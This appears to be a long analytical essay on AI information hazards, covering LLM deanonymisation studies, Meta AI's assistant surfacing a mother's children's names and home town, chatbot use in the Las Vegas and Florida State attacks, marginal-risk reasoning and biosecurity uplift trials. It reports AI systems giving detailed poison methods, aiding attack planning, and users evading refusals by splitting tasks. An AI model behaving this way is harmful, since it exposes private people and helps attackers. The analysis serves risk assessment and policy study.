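Suppose a method correctly matches 50 per cent of the people who have a match (*t*), wrongly matches 5 per cent of them (*m*), and wrongly matches 1 per cent of the people who have none (*f*). If everyone has a match, about 91 per cent of the matches it makes are correct. If only 100 people in 10,000 have one, it makes 50 correct matches and 104 wrong ones, so its precision falls to about a third.

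An investigator can reduce false identifications by accepting only the most confident matches. Lermen and colleagues calculated that if only one person in 10,000 had a match, one version of their method could still identify at least 9 per cent of those who did, at 90 per cent precision. They warn that such estimates vary a lot when matches are rare. Recall fell gradually as the number of candidate accounts grew, from 68.3 per cent with 1,000 to 55.2 per cent with 89,000, and they project about 45 per cent with a million.

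A skilled investigator could find the same clues in a person's writing, so language models add risk mainly by lowering the cost. People who write under a pseudonym have often been safe because nobody thought it worth spending hours to identify them. When identifying each person costs a few dollars, a government could search a whole forum for dissidents, or a company could match forum posts with its customers.

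Publishing such a result is an attention hazard, in Bostrom's sense, because stalkers and governments learn from it that the method works. The researchers withheld their code, data and exact prompts. They argue that anyone moderately skilled could already do the same with existing tools, and that people who rely on pseudonyms need to know this is possible.

### Meta AI and a mother's video

In September 2026 Kalie Robins, a mother in Utah, posted a video of herself and one of her two young daughters singing in the car. When the video also appeared on Facebook, Meta's AI assistant suggested the question "Who's the child passenger?" beneath it. Robins clicked on it. According to *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), the answer named both daughters, although Robins had not published either name on her account. The assistant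 then suggested questions about the girls' ages and where Robins lived.

Much of what Robins saw was already in other people's posts and the assistant only had to find it, but for other parts it had to connect one post with another.

| Information | Apparent source | Found or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The daughters' names | Posts by relatives | Found |
| A photograph of one daughter as a newborn | A post by her grandmother | Found |
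| A link between the child in the video and the named girls | The video and the family's posts | Inferred |
| The daughters' ages | Birthday posts and birth announcements | Inferred, unless a post gave the current age |
| Where the family lives | Older and newer posts about places | At least partly inferred |

Tech Times UK's *Are You F***ing Kidding Me?* (2026) reports that Robins watched the assistant connect posts about her former homes with newer information. The video had no location attached. The assistant inferred that she currently lived in a particular town. It may have found the town named in a newer post, or inferred that too by combining several clues.

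Robins also recognised a photograph she believed she had deleted years earlier. That would be a leak if Meta had kept the deleted file, but a relative might have posted a copy. Robins acknowledged she didn't know how the photograph had appeared.

Meta said that the assistant bases its answers on information the user can already see. If so, a stranger without access to the grandmother's posts should have received less information than Robins did, though anything her relatives had posted publicly would still have been available. Meta acknowledged that the assistant should not have suggested these questions to Robins and said it had fixed the problem. According to Marketplace's *How a Meta AI prompt changed one mom’s approach to online privacy* (2026), Robins had a few hundred followers when she described the experience in a second video, which spread widely.

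Under Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, the assistant could break the norms under which a family announcement was shared, even if every post it used was public. The grandmother wrote for people who would be pleased about a new baby, not for someone trying to identify a child in a car.

### Why deleting a record may not help

When a chatbot infers someone's address, there may be no web page to take down. The company that runs the chatbot could delete the answer, but the model could infer the address again from the same clues the next time somebody asked.

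A person can delete the clues instead. In the city example, removing every hint of the district would raise the number of possible authors from five to 250. But the author has to recognise the hints first, and few people would realise that mentioning a hook turn hints at where they live. Robins plans to remove identifiable pictures of her children, but she also has to ask relatives and friends to remove theirs.

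Staab and colleagues tested whether software could remove the clues automatically. They used a commercial tool to black out places, names, dates, ages and similar details, then gave GPT-4 the edited comments. The model's accuracy on location fell from about 86 to 55 per cent, even though the tool had been set to remove every place name it detected. Accuracy fell by 41.1 percentage points on traits that people could read straight from the text, but by only 7.7 points on the traits that people found hardest to infer.

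Developers could train models to refuse requests to infer personal facts from text. In the 2023 tests, Google's models refused 10.7 per cent of these requests, Anthropic's refused 2.8 per cent, and Meta's refused none. Many of Google's refusals involved comments on sensitive topics such as domestic violence, so they may have had little to do with privacy. Lermen and colleagues doubt that refusals can stop large-scale identification, because someone can split the work into tasks that look like ordinary summarising and searching. They suggest that websites limit how much user data anyone can download at once. That would make it harder to search a whole forum, but would do little to protect one person from a stalker who can go through their posts by hand.

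### If the guess is wrong

If a model attributes an account to the wrong person, that is misinformation, however confident the model was. The person named may lose their job over someone else's posts, while the real author remains anonymous.

A more cautious answer can be true and still hurt innocent people. If a model correctly reports that one of five nurses wrote a set of anonymous posts, their employer might dismiss all five. The answer would then be an information hazard to all of them, including the four who didn't write the posts, because the employer acted on true information.

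Requiring higher precision can reduce misinformation (wrong identifications) much more than it reduces the information hazard (correct ones). In the test with 987 LinkedIn profiles, the strongest method made about 535 correct identifications and 59 wrong ones at 90 per cent precision, and about 445 correct and four or five wrong at 99 per cent. The stricter setting removed more than nine tenths of the wrong identifications but less than a fifth of the correct ones. A developer who counted only the wrong ones would think the problem almost solved, although the method still exposed nearly half the people in the test.

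### If the guess exposes wrongdoing

Sometimes the anonymous author has done something wrong. If a model correctly identifies a man who has been sending death threats, the exposure harms him, as it would Bostrom's fugitive, but it is not wrong, and it benefits his victims.

This is a good reason not to treat every inference about a secret as a harm. It is a weaker reason to let people run such searches freely, because the same clues can help an employer identify the whistleblower who reported its fraud, or help a government that defines criticism as a crime find its critics. With only the posts and a user's explanation, the model can't reliably tell which case it is dealing with.

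Searching for one wrongdoer can mean profiling many innocent people. Lermen and colleagues had a model summarise about 89,000 Hacker News accounts to find those belonging to 987 LinkedIn users. If police searched a forum this way for whoever posted a threat, they would hold a description of everyone else on it, which they could later use for other purposes. Many of the matches could also be wrong if few of the people they searched for had accounts there. A court could reduce both problems by requiring police to have evidence against a particular suspect before searching, and independent evidence before acting on a match.

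## Dangerous information that is already public

Facts that are harmless separately can be dangerous together, whether they are about an anonymous author or a weapon. In 1979 the US government sued to stop a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, although the magazine said the information was already public. In January 2025, after police said that a man had used ChatGPT to help plan an explosion in Las Vegas, OpenAI also said that the information ChatGPT gave him was already public.

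### The hydrogen bomb article

Howard Morland, a freelance writer, used public sources and interviews to write the article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin. In February 1979 the magazine sent a copy to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that a significant part of the article was secret and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

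The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which makes all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons "restricted data" from the moment it exists, unless the government declassifies it. Lawyers call such information *born secret*, whereas most official secrets become secret when an official classifies them. The rule covers people who have never worked for the government or seen a classified document, so a citizen who works out a bomb design from library books has produced a secret. Disclosing it is illegal if the person has reason to believe that someone will use it to injure the United States or to help a foreign nation. The rule can even apply to information that is already public.

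The magazine argued that any diligent reader could find the article's information, and that other countries already had it or could get it. The government accepted that some of the information was public, but said the article also contained core information that nobody had published. It added that the article would be dangerous even if its information had been published before, because it explained certain concepts together for the first time.

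In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin sided with the government. He found that public sources suggested several possible designs for a hydrogen bomb, but that none correctly described the type used in American bombs. He doubted that the magazine's article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and a team of talented scientists. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country move faster by avoiding blind alleys. As an example of how one missing idea can slow research, he recalled a mistake that French physicists made in the late 1930s when calculating a nuclear chain reaction. The missing idea seems elementary now, but no nuclear physicist noticed the mistake for about a year.

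Warren also pointed out that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb about 26 years after the first American test, and he thought this cast doubt on the claim that the information was easy to get. This is weak evidence, because most countries could not have afforded the necessary industry even if they had known the design.

His main reason was what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the article would damage the freedom of the press but could be corrected later, while wrongly allowing it could result in nuclear war. He therefore issued a preliminary injunction, which temporarily barred the magazine from publishing the technical parts. As far as he knew, no American court had restrained a publication in this way before. He did not estimate how much the article would increase the chance of a war. Without such an estimate, the same reasoning could justify suppressing almost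 anything remotely connected to a catastrophe.

The injunction lasted about six months. According to Middle Tennessee State University's summary of the case, *United States v. Progressive Inc*, the government dropped the case after other newspapers published the secret, and *The Progressive* printed the article in November 1979. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), so no higher court decided whether the injunction was constitutional. The next country to claim a hydrogen bomb test was India, in 1998. The article evidently did not remove the main obstacles to building a hydrogen bomb, though it may have saved somebody time.

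### The Las Vegas explosion

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a 37-year-old US Army special forces soldier, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, shooting himself just before the explosion. Fortune (2025) reports that, according to police, he had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack. He had asked about explosives, ammunition and the legality of fireworks. Tom's Hardware reports that he sent at least 17 such questions within an hour, and that the ones police showed to reporters were in plain English, with no tricks for getting around safeguards.

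Carrier Management (2025) reports that the local sheriff, Kevin McMahill, said it was the first case he knew of in the United States in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a particular device. OpenAI replied in a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database that ChatGPT had given "information already publicly available on the internet" and had warned against harmful or illegal activities.

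Neither statement establishes whether ChatGPT made a difference, because McMahill described what Livelsberger used and OpenAI described what he could have used instead. As a special forces soldier, Livelsberger may also have known much of the information already.

### The argument from public availability

The strongest version of OpenAI's argument is that public information can be dangerous, but a chatbot's refusal to provide it prevents no harm because an attacker can use a search engine instead. The refusal does deprive students, hunters and novelists of an answer to the same question, and they far outnumber the attackers.

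*Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (Brown, 2026) applies this argument to an attack at Florida State University in April 2025 that killed two people and wounded six. The accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, had allegedly asked ChatGPT about guns, busy times at the student union and the kinds of mass shooting that attract attention. Brown argues that Ikner could have found all of this with a basic search, and that each question could have had an innocent purpose. Brown also opposes making AI companies report more users to the police, because officers would have to deal with many useless reports, innocent people would come under suspicion, and users might switch to foreign chatbots whose owners ignore American police.

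Lack of information is also often not the main obstacle to causing harm. A country without the industry to make a hydrogen bomb cannot build one from a magazine article, and someone who already has a gun needs little research to fire it. As the *Progressive* case shows, suppressing information may also fail if other people can work it out and publish it.

This argument is convincing for simple facts such as whether fireworks are legal in a particular state, which anyone can look up in a minute. It is weaker where a person would have to search for a long time or would struggle to tell good information from bad.

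### What a chatbot can add

A chatbot can create an attention hazard by telling a user which of the many published ways to hurt people would best suit that user's aims. The government created an attention hazard in the *Progressive* case when it submitted sworn evidence from the physicist Hans Bethe that the article described the essential design of hydrogen bombs. Any foreign weapons programme could learn from this evidence that the article was worth reading.

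Chatbots also reduce the time spent searching. Livelsberger asked his questions within an hour, whereas collecting the answers from separate websites might have taken longer. Someone who needs a week to prepare has more time to lose interest, and family or police have more time to notice. When Warren considered the objection that other countries would get the bomb eventually, he similarly replied that a delay can itself be very important. But saving someone ten minutes is unlikely to matter much if the attack is still weeks away.

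Public sources may contradict each other, and choosing the correct one can be the hardest part. Suppose eight descriptions of a dangerous procedure are online and only one works. Someone who cannot tell them apart and tries them in random order will need 4.5 attempts on average. A chatbot that always picks the right one reduces this to one attempt. It may also reveal information that was not already public, because none of the sources may have established which description works.

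A chatbot can also pick the wrong version. If it is right with probability *q*, and the person tries the other seven in random order after a wrong pick, then:

average attempts = *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 5 = 5 − 4*q*

A chatbot that is right 90 per cent of the time reduces the average number of attempts from 4.5 to 1.4. One that is right an eighth of the time is no better than chance, so it doesn't reduce the average. Failed attempts also cost money and may injure the attacker or alert the neighbours, so a reliable chatbot removes some of the protection that bad sources provide.

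Finally, unlike a web page, a chatbot can adapt its explanation to the reader and answer further questions. WBBJ's *Alleged Florida State shooter used ChatGPT to plan attack, victim’s attorneys claim* describes an example from Ikner's chat logs. Three minutes before the shooting began, he asked how to make a shotgun ready to fire. ChatGPT explained in detail and offered to tailor the answer if he had a different model. The manufacturer's manual presumably had the same information, but he would have had to find the right manual and the right page. This answer may not have affected the attack, though, because the gunman fired a handgun, according to PBS.

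### Marginal risk

The harm that a model adds to what people could already do is its *marginal risk*. In its simplest form:

marginal risk = (chance of harm with the model − chance of harm without it) × severity

Suppose that 1,000 people each attempt an attack, and that 10 would succeed using only search engines, while 15 would succeed if they also had a model. The model therefore accounts for five successful attacks and raises each person's chance of success by half a percentage point. If a successful attack injures four people on average, the model adds 20 injuries.

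Whether information is public doesn't determine how many attacks a model makes possible. Even if every fact that the 15 attackers used had been on the public web, the model would still account for five of the attacks, because it helped people find, choose or apply those facts. Public availability explains only why the other 10 attackers would have succeeded without the model.

The correctness of a model's answers doesn't measure how much harm the model adds. If 1,000 would-be attackers all receive the same correct answer, but 985 fail anyway and 10 would have succeeded without it, then only five succeed because of the model. Counting correct answers would give 1,000, and counting successful attackers who used the model would give 15.

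The figure of five is also a net figure. The model might help seven people who would otherwise have failed, and mislead two who would otherwise have succeeded.

This simple formula assumes that the model doesn't change how many people try or how bad each attack is. The table shows what happens if it does.

| Situation | People who try | Share who succeed | Injuries per success | Total injuries | Added by the model |
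|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines alone | 1,000 | 1% | 4 | 40 | – |
| Model raises the success rate | 1,000 | 1.5% | 4 | 60 | 20 |
| Model only makes attacks worse | 1,000 | 1% | 5 | 50 | 10 |
| Model raises the success rate and leads 200 more people to try | 1,200 | 1.5% | 4 | 72 | 32 |

The question about busy times at the student union could belong in the third row. A gunman can attack at any hour, but the size of the crowd affects how many people he can hurt.

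A model can also reduce the danger. According to a lawsuit over the Florida shooting, ChatGPT advised Ikner to see a therapist and twice directed him to a suicide prevention hotline. The company that runs a chatbot may also notice that a user is planning an attack, which the publisher of a book cannot do. *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (McQue, 2026) describes court filings about the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to the filings, which quote the alleged shooter's chats with ChatGPT, OpenAI did not alert the authorities despite internal warnings. If a company reports a plan in time and the police act on it, an attacker who used a chatbot could be less likely to succeed than one who used a library.

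The result also depends on what "without the model" means. Suppose ten companies offer equally capable chatbots. If one of them starts refusing dangerous questions, attackers can use the other nine, and 15 people still succeed. Each company can truthfully say that its marginal risk is zero, although the ten chatbots together account for five attacks. A company deciding whether to refuse has some reason to compare its model with its rivals'. A government writing a rule for all ten should compare them with a world that has only search engines and books.

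### What Kapoor and colleagues asked for

Debates about marginal risk often concern open-weight models, because developers can't monitor or withdraw them after release. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argued that researchers should measure the danger of such models relative to closed models or existing technology, such as web search. A model that repeats biological facts from Wikipedia, for example, may just duplicate an existing risk.

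They proposed that a study of misuse should have six parts:

1. Describe the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Establish how much risk exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or laws.
4. Give evidence of how much risk the models add.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

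The researchers assessed seven earlier studies on topics including scams, disinformation and biological weapons. They judged six of them incomplete, meaning that those studies were not enough by themselves to show that open models had increased the risk to society. They said this didn't make the studies wrong.

Their preliminary analyses reached opposite conclusions for two kinds of misuse. They judged that open models added little to the risk of attackers finding software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools for this and defenders could use the models too. But they found that open models added considerably to the risk of fake sexual images of real people. Image editors had long made such images possible, but open models could be adapted to depict a specific person and made the images much easier for non-experts to produce. Attackers had older tools in both cases, so the existence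 of those tools did not determine how much risk the models added.

The judgement about software flaws applied to the models of early 2024, and the researchers expected such assessments to change as models improved. They also acknowledged that their framework does not weigh a model's risks against its benefits, so even a complete study would not settle whether a developer should release the model.

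### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

Police and prosecutors can obtain evidence that researchers rarely see, including an attacker's conversations with a chatbot. In April 2026, the Florida Attorney General's Office announced a criminal investigation into OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). Prosecutors had reviewed the chat logs of Ikner, the accused shooter, and Uthmeier said that if ChatGPT were a person, it would face murder charges.

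Uthmeier said that ChatGPT had advised Ikner on what gun and ammunition to use and what time to go to the campus, according to WYSU (2026). It is unclear whether Ikner followed the suggestions, according to a news report reproduced by Bearing Arms (2026), a gun-rights website. If he ignored them, the advice added nothing to the attack. OpenAI responded much as it had after the Las Vegas explosion, saying that ChatGPT gave factual answers that people could find in many public sources.

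Fortune (2026) reports that prosecutors were also investigating whether ChatGPT had "aided or abetted" the crime. Somebody can aid a crime that would have succeeded anyway, as a second lookout does at a burglary, so prosecutors could decide to bring charges without estimating how much ChatGPT changed the outcome.

Florida's civil case is broader still. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June, alleges that ChatGPT has aided mass shooters, encouraged suicide and made minors addicted. In September the state asked for a temporary injunction. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that the request cited the collection of children's data and AI agents that had bypassed safety restraints. These may be good reasons to regulate OpenAI, but they are not evidence about what Ikner would have done without ChatGPT.

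A private lawsuit could come closer. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the shooting, has sued OpenAI for negligence and wrongful death, among other claims. Such claims usually require proof that the defendant's conduct helped to cause the death, but the court may never reach that question. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. The parties also disagree about whether the First Amendment protects the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The First Amendment was also at issue in the *Progressive* case, but Warren was deciding whether to stop a publication in advance, whereas Joshi wants compensation for harm that has already happened.

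Besides reading the chat logs, investigators could check whether an attacker had already found the same facts elsewhere, and whether the plan changed after a particular answer. To test the claim that the information was easy to find, they could ask volunteers to use a search engine to look for harmless facts that are similarly hard to find, and record how long it takes and how often they get it wrong.

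Even a thorough investigation of one attack could leave it uncertain whether the model made the difference. In the example with 1,000 people, all 15 successful attackers used the model. If it misled nobody who would otherwise have succeeded, it made the difference for five of them, but the chat logs of all 15 might look much the same. Investigations also tend to start with people who carried out an attack, while calculating a success rate requires knowing how many others asked similar questions and then failed or gave up. To estimate the model's effect, researchers need to compare similar people working with and without a model, as some have done in experiments on biological tasks.

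## Poison and pathogen questions put to ChatGPT

On 25 July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons, and that it had given some of them detailed instructions. Such questions surged after OpenAI upgraded the chatbot in summer 2025, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). OpenAI banned the users but did not tell the authorities.

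Pearl (2026) notes in *Report Says ‘Hundreds’ of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* that the Journal doesn't fully explain how these questions came to light, but strongly implies that they came from ordinary users rather than tests of the system. The Journal's sources included current and former employees of AI companies, policy advisers and researchers who study biological weapons. The table separates what OpenAI told the newspaper from what others said.

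| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Most of the questions were about poisons | OpenAI |
| OpenAI alerts the police when it judges that a user poses a credible, real-world danger | OpenAI |
| Experts on biology and terrorism reviewed the exchanges and judged some answers "deadly accurate" | Unnamed people familiar with the matter |
| A high school biology student could have followed some of the instructions | OpenAI employees |

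The claims about accuracy and ease of use matter most for judging the danger, but outsiders cannot check them. Keeping the exchanges private makes sense because publishing them would spread the instructions.

OpenAI also told the Journal that it designs its models to refuse harmful requests and can disrupt attempts to obtain dangerous biological information. If it alerts the police to every credible danger, it must have judged that none of these users posed one. That could be right, since students, crime writers and people testing the chatbot's limits may all ask about poisons. But *“부모 살해할 거야” 독극물 제조법 묻자 술술… AI의 섬뜩한 친절* (김, 2026), a Korean account of the investigation, describes a user who told ChatGPT in early 2026 that the poison was for killing their parents and still received a detailed method. This person may also have been testing ChatGPT, but a pharmacist who heard the same thing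 would not have explained the method.

No federal law required OpenAI to report any of this. A bill introduced in June 2026, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents, including biological and chemical threats, within seven days. Banning an account stops further questions from it, but the user still has the answers already received.

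### What an accurate answer adds

How much harm the answers add depends on what the users could have done without them, as with the Las Vegas explosion. Pearl argues that reliable books are probably more dangerous than chatbots for now. Similarly, an earlier OpenAI study of how people search for biological information found that papers with detailed methods were easier to find than its researchers had expected, even for quite dangerous pathogens.

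However, researchers write such papers for other specialists. If a chatbot can turn one into instructions for a high school student, many more people can understand the method, though they might not be able to carry it out.

The answer may also differ between poisons and pathogens. A poison harms the people exposed to it, while some pathogens can spread from one victim to the next. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic prioritizes pathogens that could cause a pandemic. It reasons that chemical attackers would probably need many smaller attacks to cause a comparable catastrophe, which would give the authorities more chances to stop them. This priority is sensible for a company worried about mass deaths, but a user who wants to poison two relatives can do so without causing a catastrophe. Most of the questions OpenAI described were about poisons, while most of the published experiments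 are about viruses and biological weapons.

### What written instructions leave out

*Tacit knowledge* is practical skill that is hard to put into words. In a biology laboratory, it includes keeping samples uncontaminated and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Researchers usually learn these skills by watching a colleague and practising, so a novice may follow a correct protocol exactly and still fail.

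Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* describes scientists who doubt that chatbots make biological weapons easy to produce. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai who used to work in a Defense Department laboratory, compares viruses to complex machines. There is some historical support for this doubt. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and plenty of money in the 1990s, but its attempts at biological attacks apparently killed nobody. Its chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people, so experience with pathogens may be a poor guide to the danger from poisons.

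In Bostrom's terms, a skill that people learn by watching is closer to a template hazard than to a data hazard, and a text chatbot is a poor way to pass it on. But a video can show what a healthy culture looks like, and a user can photograph a failed experiment and ask a model what went wrong. Machines can also do some of the handwork. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of the evidence, describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote scripts that successfully directed a laboratory robot to assemble pieces of DNA.

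Experts disagree about how much protection tacit knowledge provides. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that contends this barrier is overstated and reports that recent models can accurately guide a user through producing a live human virus. A novice may still fail with accurate guidance, so researchers have had to test people as well as models.

### Tests of knowledge and planning

In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students worked on five written research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half to use only the internet. The biologists assigned GPT-4 used a version that didn't refuse dangerous questions.

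Graders who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 scored the answers out of ten. Access to the model raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students. Neither gain was statistically significant, so both could easily have arisen by chance. The trial was too small to detect anything but a very large effect. OpenAI withheld the full list of tasks and the grading guide as information hazards. It also used a different pathogen for each task so that no participant would learn too much about any one.

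A year later, the Virology Capabilities Test compared models newer than GPT-4 with virologists on questions about laboratory problems, such as why an experiment had failed. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 did best, answering 43.8 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 22.1 per cent for virologists answering questions in their own areas of expertise. It outscored 94 per cent of the virologists.

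The virologists' score looks surprisingly low because each question lists between four and ten statements, and an answer counts only if it identifies every true one. On a question with five statements, someone who judges each statement correctly 74 per cent of the time, independently of the others, will get the whole question right about 22 per cent of the time (0.74⁵). At 85 per cent per statement, this rises to about 44 per cent. So although the model scored twice as high as the virologists, its advantage on each statement may have been much smaller.

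Developers were still using the test in November 2026. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the full version has 279 questions, 172 of which require images. It leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures knowledge relevant to misuse, not whether someone could carry out an attack from start to finish.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people without biological training could use this knowledge. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, alternating between the internet alone and the internet plus AI models. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds each worked on long computer-based tasks under one of these two conditions. The models included OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude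 Opus 4.

Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with the models as with the internet alone (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). With the models, they also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI, so the comparison somewhat favours the novices. About 90 per cent of participants said they had little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information despite the models' safeguards.

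The models often did better alone than with a novice's help. The participants were apparently asking poor questions, or failing to recognise good answers.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

All of these tasks took place on paper or on a screen. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little or no laboratory experience do laboratory work in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The trial ran from June to August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use AI models as well. Staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

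Participants in the AI group could choose among leading models from three companies. They started with Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, several versions of Gemini 2.5 from Google, and OpenAI models including o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.5. Participants also got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when those came out in August. The models ran without the extra programs that companies use to block dangerous biological answers.

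The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The tasks resemble the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but the researchers chose a virus not known to cause disease. They gave participants a goal for each task and a fully equipped laboratory, but no protocol and no training beyond safety instruction and a four-hour introduction to AI models.

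Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) completed all three tasks. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger (79.7 against 62.5 per cent) and statistically significant. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

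When Hong and colleagues split the work into 22 smaller steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. The models evidently helped people start and make progress, though few in either group finished.

### Why high scores did not carry over to the bench

In each Virology Capabilities Test question, an expert has already described the problem in the correct technical terms. A novice in a lab has to notice that something is wrong, decide which details matter and describe them. A photograph might make up for a poor description, but 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image.

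Hong and colleagues also found that the models often gave wrong answers when participants asked which pieces of DNA and which materials to use. An expert might catch such a mistake, but a novice may miss it and lose days. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the other group but was no more likely to request the right ones. During the trial, people with AI came to think it less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it.

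A simple model shows how good advice can have a limited effect. Let *k* be the probability that a novice makes every planning decision correctly, and *h* the probability that the novice then carries out the handwork correctly:

probability of success = *k* × *h*

Suppose *h* is 0.1 and an AI model raises *k* from 0.5 to 0.9. The novice's chance of success rises from 5 to 9 per cent. Even perfect advice could not raise it above 10 per cent unless the novice's handwork also improved.

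That increase of four percentage points would nearly double the number of people who succeed. But in a trial with 77 people in each group, one would expect about four successes without the model and seven with it, a difference that could easily be due to luck.

### What the trial can and cannot rule out

A null result means that a study did not find a difference, which is weaker than showing that no difference exists. On the main measure, Hong and colleagues calculated a *risk ratio*, the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it:

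risk ratio = (4 ÷ 77) ÷ (5 ÷ 76) = 0.79

The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true success rate with only the internet was 6.6 per cent, the rate with AI could plausibly have been between about 1.6 and 17 per cent. The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not enable most novices to complete the three tasks, but much weaker evidence that they made no difference.

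The researchers planned the trial expecting 18.8 per cent of people to succeed without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, but far fewer did. With so few successes, they calculated, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

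The result also depends on who took part and what they had to do. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. But the trial supplied a laboratory and its materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and tested each task separately. The models are all more than a year old, and newer ones may give fewer wrong answers or explain techniques better.

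In the internet group, five people with almost no laboratory experience and no teacher or AI completed all three tasks in eight weeks. Far more people than expected also succeeded at growing cells, which the researchers had thought would depend heavily on tacit knowledge. The need for tacit knowledge was a barrier for most people in the trial, but some overcame it with practice, and an attacker may have more than eight weeks.

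### How developers have rated their models

AI companies have had to choose safeguards before this question is settled. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out risk categories, and the company applies stronger safeguards to models in higher ones. In June 2025, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected some successors of o3 to reach the high-risk category for biology (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI was concerned about "novice uplift", in which a model enables someone with little scientific knowledge to make a biological weapon.

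The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which summarises the Journal's investigation, reports that OpenAI internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk that summer but lowered its rating in the autumn, even though employees kept finding problematic answers after its release. The lower rating could reflect new test results or a wish to refuse fewer questions, and outsiders would need to see the evidence behind the decision to know which.

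Since it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic has required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for its more capable models. These include tighter security against theft of the weights and *classifiers*, which are separate programs that check questions and answers and block dangerous ones. Less capable models have the less strict ASL-2 protections, which rely more on training the model to refuse.

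In one trial, participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

| Help available | Average score | Compared with internet alone | Safeguards Anthropic chose for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet alone | 25% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70 times | ASL-2 |
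| Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 times | ASL-3 |

Opus 4 fell below the threshold of 2.8 times that Anthropic had set for requiring ASL-3. Every plan written with its help also contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Anthropic nonetheless applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution because, taking all its tests together, it was no longer comfortable ruling out the danger. The classification does not show that Opus 4 could have enabled a novice to build a weapon.

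The evidence for later models is less direct. Anthropic did not repeat the planning trial on Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February 2026, because it reserves such expensive trials for models that might need only the weaker safeguards. Opus 4.6 scored 48.3 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, but Anthropic used the test only to follow the trend because all its models already exceeded the human score of 22.1 per cent. The company rated its models' contribution to the risk of catastrophe from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It added that it was hard to tell from test scores how much a model would help a real attacker over several months.

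### Five research programmes

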